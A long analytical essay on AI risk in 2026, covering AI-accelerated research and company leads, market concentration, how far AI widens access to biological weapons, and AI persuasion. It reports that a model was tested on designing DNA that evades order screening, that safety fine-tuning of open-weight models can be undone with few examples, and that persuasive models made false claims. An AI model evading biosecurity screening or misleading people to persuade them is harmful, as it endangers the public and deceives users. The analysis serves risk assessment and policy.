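Leads are simplest to compare in months of progress at the old pace. If research runs twice as fast, a company with a four-month lead is ahead by 4 × 2 = 8 months of old progress. If research runs ten times as fast, the company is ahead by 4 × 10 = 40 months, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and October 2025.

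This calculation assumes that the rival follows the leader's path four months behind, speeding up by the same amount once its models are as good as the leader's were when the leader sped up. Different assumptions about the rival give very different gaps. The table shows the size of an initial four-month gap one year after the leader speeds up, in months of progress at the old pace.

| What the rival does | Leader at twice the old pace | Leader at ten times the old pace |
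|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 16 | 112 |
| Reaches the leader's speed four months later | 8 | 40 |
| Speeds up on the same day as the leader | 4 | 4 |

If both speed up on the same day, the lead shrinks in calendar time. A gap that would have taken the rival four months to cover at the old pace takes two months at twice that pace, or about twelve days at ten times that pace.

When rivals accelerate therefore matters more than whether they do. A rival that can rent the leader's best model may get much of the speed-up at once and stay close. If the leader keeps that model internal, every rival must first build an equally good research assistant and so gets the speed-up late. The fixed multiples are also a simplification. If the leader's pace keeps rising during the four months, the gap will be larger than those multiples suggest.

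### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied this acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

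The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

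These figures cover well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex real-world work. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

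Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. It also includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so the public cannot check its finding that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Even the full version might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

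Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but if it was right, a lack of know-how is a barrier for other developers, and a leak could lower it.

Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. In its public report in August, it said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible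 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A competitor or government that relied on the public statement would have known less about Anthropic's pace than METR did.

METR's estimates imply that a four-month lead equals about 7.6 months of progress at the earlier pace, with a range of 4.4 to 11.6 months across its alternative analyses. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by a similar amount on cyber skills through most of 2025, and this did not leave everyone else defenceless. The assessment therefore supports a mild version of Cotra's premise about speed, but gives little support to the premise that no other system could defend against the leader's.

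It also covers only one company, so it cannot show whether or when OpenAI and Google accelerated by as much, though they may well have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research. Rivals can use public models too, so they may get some of the benefit before their own models catch up.

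### Why faster researchers may not mean much faster progress

Raising overall progress from twice its old pace to ten times may be very hard. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

Cotra's calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the computation used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms used to provide half of the growth and more computation the other half. If computation keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up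 and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, which means algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times as much because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

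A company's lead should be multiplied by the pace of progress, not by the speed of its researchers. In Cotra's own model, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace, so a four-month lead is worth eight months of progress at the old pace, not forty. If the model is extended to a tenfold pace, with computing power still growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 14.5 to 19 times as fast, and labour would have to increase by a factor of roughly 210 to 360. AI systems might eventually supply that much labour, since a company can run many copies of a model, but the copies would compete with experiments for the same chips.

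Other work can slow researchers down even when AI writes their code. In a July staff note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code output implied about productivity. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers shifting their time to other work because extra code was worth little without it. Or coding may have sped up much less, but extra code was very valuable. Neither possibility implies that researchers did eight times as much research.

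Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. Each improvement gives researchers better AI, which speeds up the search for the next improvement, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether her argument or the weak-feedback reply is right depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. A single year of data, most of it redacted, is not enough to settle that. Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that AI systems may be building better AI systems largely by themselves in 2027, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could appear.

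### Copying and interchangeable models

Rivals can also shorten the lead by copying. If a competitor can reproduce each result in one month instead of four, then even if progress becomes ten times faster, the gap will equal only ten months of progress at the old pace. Keeping a model internal prevents distillation, but not theft, researchers changing employers, or the kind of independent discovery that let OpenAI catch up with Mythos Preview. AI could speed up some of these too.

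Many investors expect models to become interchangeable. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue that new frontier models become commodities within months, so lasting wealth goes to whoever holds the scarce positions AI must pass through to be useful. They compare this with the railways, where men who had never built a locomotive made the great fortunes. The analysts in Xu's summary also expected models to become alike and value to move to data and computing infrastructure.

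Evidence from China gives this view some support. Baker (2026) notes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that China's index of AI technology shares fell by 40% even as Chinese models took a growing share of the world market. Share prices fall for many reasons, but this shows that a popular model doesn't necessarily make its owners rich. The rapid revenue growth of American frontier companies is evidence against the view, since customers were paying them more and more despite cheaper alternatives.

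If models became interchangeable, the leading companies' profits would fall more than their control would. If three companies sell equally good models and nobody else can afford to make one, prices may be low, but those three companies still decide what the models refuse to do. Models that companies keep for internal use are not on the market, so they cannot become interchangeable in this way.

### Four possible markets

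Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, separates these possibilities into four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where the value goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure, with a few large model producers |
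| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose ones largely are | Low | Firms with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers |

High capital requirements keep the strongest general-purpose models in a few hands in both the Big AI and Brent Crude AI scenarios. In Brent Crude AI, named after the oil benchmark, the leading companies' models are much the same, so each company could use its own to defend against the others. Cotra's single dominant company fits much better with Big AI, where each new generation still brings gains and costs more than the last. In Specialized Frontiers, a company might lead in one field, such as drug design, without leading in anything else.

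Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though in different parts of the industry. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every scenario. Even in Generic AI, the most open scenario for model builders, European firms still depend on large cloud companies and on hardware made elsewhere. The scenarios show which conditions lead to which outcomes, but not how likely each one is. The high valuations of frontier developers make sense only in Big AI, so investors have in effect bet on that scenario.

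### What a market bust would do

That bet looked less secure in November 2026. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that two weeks of sharp stock market swings had people from Silicon Valley to the White House asking what would happen if the boom ended. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railways could make the dominant firms larger by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

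If investors stopped lending to AI companies and buying their shares, a company with its own profits could keep building, and could hire the staff and buy the chips and models of one that had run out of cash. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the AI boom out of large profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic, with comparatively modest revenues, relied on outside money. There is a precedent in American railway construction, which went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). At the peak in the early 1870s, railway spending reached nearly 5% of GDP.

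The investor Ruchir Sharma expects a similar shake-out. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises his view that a rise in long-term interest rates could set off a crash in which many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups would disappear and the few survivors would come out stronger.

The largest companies are less safe than this account suggests, because they too have begun to rely on debt. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. In a crash, a company that has borrowed heavily may have to sell data centres instead of buying them, and cheap second-hand computing power would help newcomers. A bust might also cut the leaders' research budgets by more than their followers', which would shorten the time followers need to catch up. Wheeler's outcome is most likely if the crash ruins companies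 that depend on outside capital but spares profitable ones, and competition authorities approve the purchases.

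## How far AI widens access to biological weapons

An attacker who wants a biological weapon may not need the newest AI model. If a model that anyone can download already provides enough information, it matters little that only a few companies can afford to train a newer one. How much AI widens access therefore depends on how much of the work a model can do, and much of that work takes place in a laboratory.

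### From information to a weapon

Someone who wants to use a biological weapon needs to know what to make and how, but information alone is not enough. They also need hands-on skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge because it is hard to pass on in writing. And they need materials, equipment, a way to test whether the product works and a way to deliver it to victims.

These stages have stopped well-funded people. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it still failed to make a working biological weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the skill, material and equipment through his job.

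Suppose, for illustration, that there are six stages and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If AI raises the chance at the knowledge stage to 90%, the total triples to about 0.2%. If AI does the same at two more stages, the total is 27 times the original, or about 2%. Real stages are not independent, because a person who is good at one is often good at others, and an attacker who fails can try again. But the example shows why strong help with knowledge alone may make little difference, while help at several stages could make a large one.

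Different people also get stuck at different stages. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that before testing a model, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Otherwise, people may assume that a reassuring result about novices applies to everyone. A novice lacks nearly everything on that list. A trained biologist has the skill and often a laboratory, an organised group may have money and several specialists, and a state can train its own experts and build its own facilities. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries must rely mostly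 on deterrence against a state.

### What models know

AI models have outscored most human experts on written biology tests for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives more recent results from a virology test that includes images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.221. Two slightly older Claude models scored 0.55 and 0.59, but their order reversed when Anthropic used an earlier version of the test. Differences this small are almost no evidence of which model is more dangerous.

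This kind of knowledge is also available in open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

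The finding comes from one written test of tacit knowledge, which measures whether a model can describe a skill, and that is easier than exercising it. The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that gpt-oss added little to what people could already get, although OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new capability for harm. Still, by August 2025 anyone with a suitable server could get written advice on laboratory problems that was nearly as good as OpenAI's best, without a provider monitoring their use.

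Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, though developers cannot be sure of finding all of it.

People without training in biology can use some of this knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares two trials published in February 2026, one on computer-based tasks and one in a laboratory. On the computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' capabilities.

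### Active Site's laboratory trial

The laboratory trial had a much less dramatic result. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025, and it is the largest public study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

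Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

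Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average. On tasks that many people never finished, those with AI tended to get further.

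When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because people without AI had a lower completion rate than planned, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

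In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A smaller increase in outbreak risk than in laboratory success makes sense if the other stages of an attack still stop most attackers.

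The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified some tasks. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask anyone for help and could work only during sessions over eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take years.

### Why a high score may not mean success at the bench

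Experts write the test questions and include the relevant facts, but a beginner whose experiment has failed must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, even though people judge the health of cells largely by looking at them.

A beginner also has trouble spotting a bad answer. An expert may discard one wrong suggestion out of five and lose a few minutes, while a beginner may spend a week on it. This probably helps explain why people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Their opinion of it fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

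A later analysis of the transcripts weakens the claim, made by some people, that the trial proved hands-on skill was the real barrier. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND to reconstruct what participants had done in one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right components and method, and this part of the task is pure analysis.

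Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination of components in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded, and 41% of those did. The original coding made it look as if about four in five had failed at the bench, because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right components even though many had also requested wrong ones.

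Much of what looked like a lack of skill was therefore bad planning, often based on bad advice from models. If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Only another laboratory trial could measure how many more people would finish the work with the better advice.

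Some scientists at SecureBio, including Mak, doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The Active Site results partly support this view, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 93% of the same group did not complete the core tasks. Tacit knowledge covers many skills, and some are evidently much easier to learn than others.

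### What current models add for trained people

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, after either making or obtaining it. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of such weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, partly as a precaution because it is hard to be sure, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

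The judgement about CB-2 rests largely on people who worked with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed. Biology experts rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Their median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and none of them gave it a 4.

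Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows, who had less relevant expertise, to design a new or enhanced agent. Reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible because of serious gaps in the laboratory work and operations. Across these exercises, the model's answers were too optimistic about practical obstacles until someone challenged them, and some of its figures were guesses or wrong by a factor of ten. Users carried such errors into their plans unless they knew what to challenge.

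Another exercise suggests that trained biologists using AI can work well outside their specialty. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, each with help from someone skilled at using AI. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise had only five teams, and none worked without AI for comparison.

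Mythos 5.2, released in November, improved on this somewhat. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two further exercises from the model's system card. Graders estimated that what the teams produced in 16 hours, or two working days, would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

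Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubted that these methods would give advance warning when a model did cross it. Zhang recounts that the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, though this is weaker than evidence that it could.

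AI agents, which can run software and carry out long tasks by themselves, have also changed who can use specialised biological design tools. These tools used to require computing skills that many biologists lack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents make some design work possible for more people and also "raise the ceiling", since an expert can try far more designs than before. The expert benefits less if the main limit is making and testing designs rather than the number of designs, because the extra designs would mostly wait for laboratory work.

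Laboratory automation could widen access to biological weapons by reducing the skill a user needs. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a system in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its breakdowns. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work with the system. The person making a request needs less skill, but other people still have to supply that skill and can refuse to help.

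### Controls outside the model

A provider can filter questions to a model it hosts, though this hinders some ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. These filters don't apply to an open-weight model on a private server, so other controls have to work regardless of which model an attacker uses.

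The main checkpoint for stopping someone from getting material for a biological weapon is at the companies that make DNA to order. Laboratories routinely buy genetic material from these companies because it is easier than making their own. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms. If they match, staff can ask who the customer is and why they need it, and can refuse to fill the order. An attacker with excellent advice from an AI may therefore still be unable to get the material.

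Screening of DNA orders has several gaps. It protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it, but checks take time and money, so companies that screen are at a disadvantage unless the law requires their competitors to screen too. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so no outside company checks what they make. Software that looks for known dangers may miss a new design that does not resemble them. A customer with a respectable employer may pass every check, and someone who already works with a dangerous organism may not need to order anything.

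Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. It blocked the work voluntarily, and could do so only because the scientists were using a hosted model. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), which followed this account, describes gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules for risky research, and warns that there are no legal guardrails against this kind of misuse.

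AI might also help people get around screening. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design DNA that would escape detection and still function. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic puts little weight on this result and plans to drop the test, because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. The result still suggests that screening cannot rely indefinitely on matching sequences to a list, and that checks on customers will matter more.

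Suppliers of other materials and equipment, and companies that carry out experiments for clients, can make similar checks. The operators of an automated laboratory that took orders from anyone would need to check each experiment's purpose as well as its safety. These checks work best against a lone novice, who has no institution to vouch for them. They are weaker against an organised group with a plausible front company, and weakest against a state that can make its own supplies.

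### Beginners and experts

The table gives a rough judgement of what AI had added at each stage by December 2026, and for whom.

| Stage | What AI adds | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A great deal | Novices on written tests, and trained biologists outside their specialty in practice |
| Hands-on skill | A little with 2025 models, and perhaps more with newer ones | Novices, since trained people already have it |
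| Materials | Advice on what to get, but not the materials | People who can already order them |
| Equipment | Little without an automated laboratory | Groups and states that can pay for automation |
| Testing | Faster analysis and more designs to try | Experts, organised groups and states with laboratories |
| Delivery | Help with planning, which no public trial has tested | Unclear |

Biological knowledge is already widely available, including to people who run their own models. Reliable judgement about that knowledge is scarcer, though newer models make fewer basic mistakes. Practical skill, controlled materials, a suitable laboratory and a means of testing are scarcer still, and downloading a model does not provide them. A state can have all of these without AI, so AI mostly helps it work faster.

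Whether beginners or experts benefit more depends on the measure. Beginners improve more on written questions because they know so little to begin with. On work that might lead to a weapon, the evidence suggests that people with training gain more. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' written plans by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet.

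Those trials stopped at written plans, and no laboratory trial like Active Site's seems to have tested trained biologists. Such a trial would probably be more informative than another with beginners, because a small improvement could get a trained person past the last obstacle, while a beginner might improve a great deal and still fail. The five cases Anthropic reported also involved scientists, but that is weak evidence, since a provider may notice a scientist's technical questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones.

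So far, AI has made biological knowledge available to almost anyone and has made trained people more capable, but no one has shown that it can take a beginner all the way to a weapon. The number of people who could make one has probably grown mainly among those with some scientific training, though nobody has a good estimate by how much.

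## Whether AI persuasion could amount to mind control, and who would hold it

Changing someone's mind takes only words, which a language model can supply by itself, whereas making a biological weapon takes materials and a laboratory. Some people therefore fear that AI will become so persuasive that whoever controls it can rule without force. Bostrom, for instance, thought mind control could help make a bad world government permanent. How seriously to take this fear depends on how strongly AI can influence people and on who can get them to listen.

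### A test for mind control

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons without hiding its goal, and works only if those facts and reasons stand up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion restricts a person's choices, as a threat does, and can succeed without changing any belief. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls manipulation a form of power because it gets people to do things they were not initially inclined to do.

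Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one influential account defines it as hidden influence. That covers subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. The literature on free will also discusses "global manipulation", in which someone reprograms most of a person's mental states, for example by intervening directly in the brain. A chatbot can't do that, because it affects the brain only through words the person reads or hears.

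An influence amounts to mind control if it changes people's beliefs or choices reliably, without their informed awareness, and against their interests. "Reliably" means that it works on most of the people it targets and lasts long enough to matter. Informed awareness means knowing who is trying to influence you and what they want. This definition, based on effects, is more useful than one that requires direct intervention in the brain, which would exclude every chatbot, however much power it gave its owner.

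By this test, an honest argument is not mind control even if it persuades nearly everyone. For example, a doctor who persuades 95% of patients to take a useful medicine by explaining the evidence has acted openly and for their benefit.

A companion chatbot could come closer to mind control if its developer tuned its flattery to make lonely users spend more than they can afford. The users would know they were talking to a machine but not what the flattery was for, and they would end up worse off. There seems to be no experiment on how reliably this would work. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that researchers may still need to study.

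A subtly biased adviser meets the awareness condition most easily, because no single answer looks like an attempt to persuade. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. One such remark would rarely change a vote, so the adviser can't reliably sway any one person, but a tiny average shift across millions of people could be quite predictable.

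### The main experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of the experiments. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

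A study in *Nature* the same month, with some of the same researchers, tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that advocated for one of the main candidates. Science News reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Harris one moved Trump voters about 2.3 points the other way. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one participant in 25 in the US, and one in ten in the other two countries, said they had changed how they intended to vote.

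Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It also beat canvassers from a professional fundraising firm by 5.9 points. When AI and the canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by about three times as much as the canvassers did.

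| Study | People | What the AI tried to change | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Agreement with political statements | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| *Nature* voter study, 2025 | 5,954 | Support for a less preferred candidate | About 2 to 4 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third of the US effect left after a month |
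| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions | 2,782 who answered again later | Agreement with UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 2,888 | Giving from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

In the longest follow-up, about 85% of the shift that AI had produced had disappeared. The human persuaders' effect lasted no better, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

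*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support a cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters even if it changed no one's opinion.

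### What makes AI persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

AI's main advantage is the amount of information it can produce. In the 2025 experiments, models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that campaigners value, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

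The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Coaching the debaters, by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

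Personal data made models more persuasive, but by much less than people often fear. In the 2025 experiments, telling models about a person's opinions and background added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Model size had a moderate effect, with ten times as much training computation predicting a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Developers can evidently change a model's persuasiveness in the last stages of training, perhaps without meaning to.

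More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, this fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to argue using facts. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 studies, told Science News that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. In the voter study, models advocating right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although they were instructed to be fact-based, according to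 Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Listeners in the 2026 contest were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This blurs the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, because a listener may feel that they are weighing evidence when a fifth or more of it is wrong.

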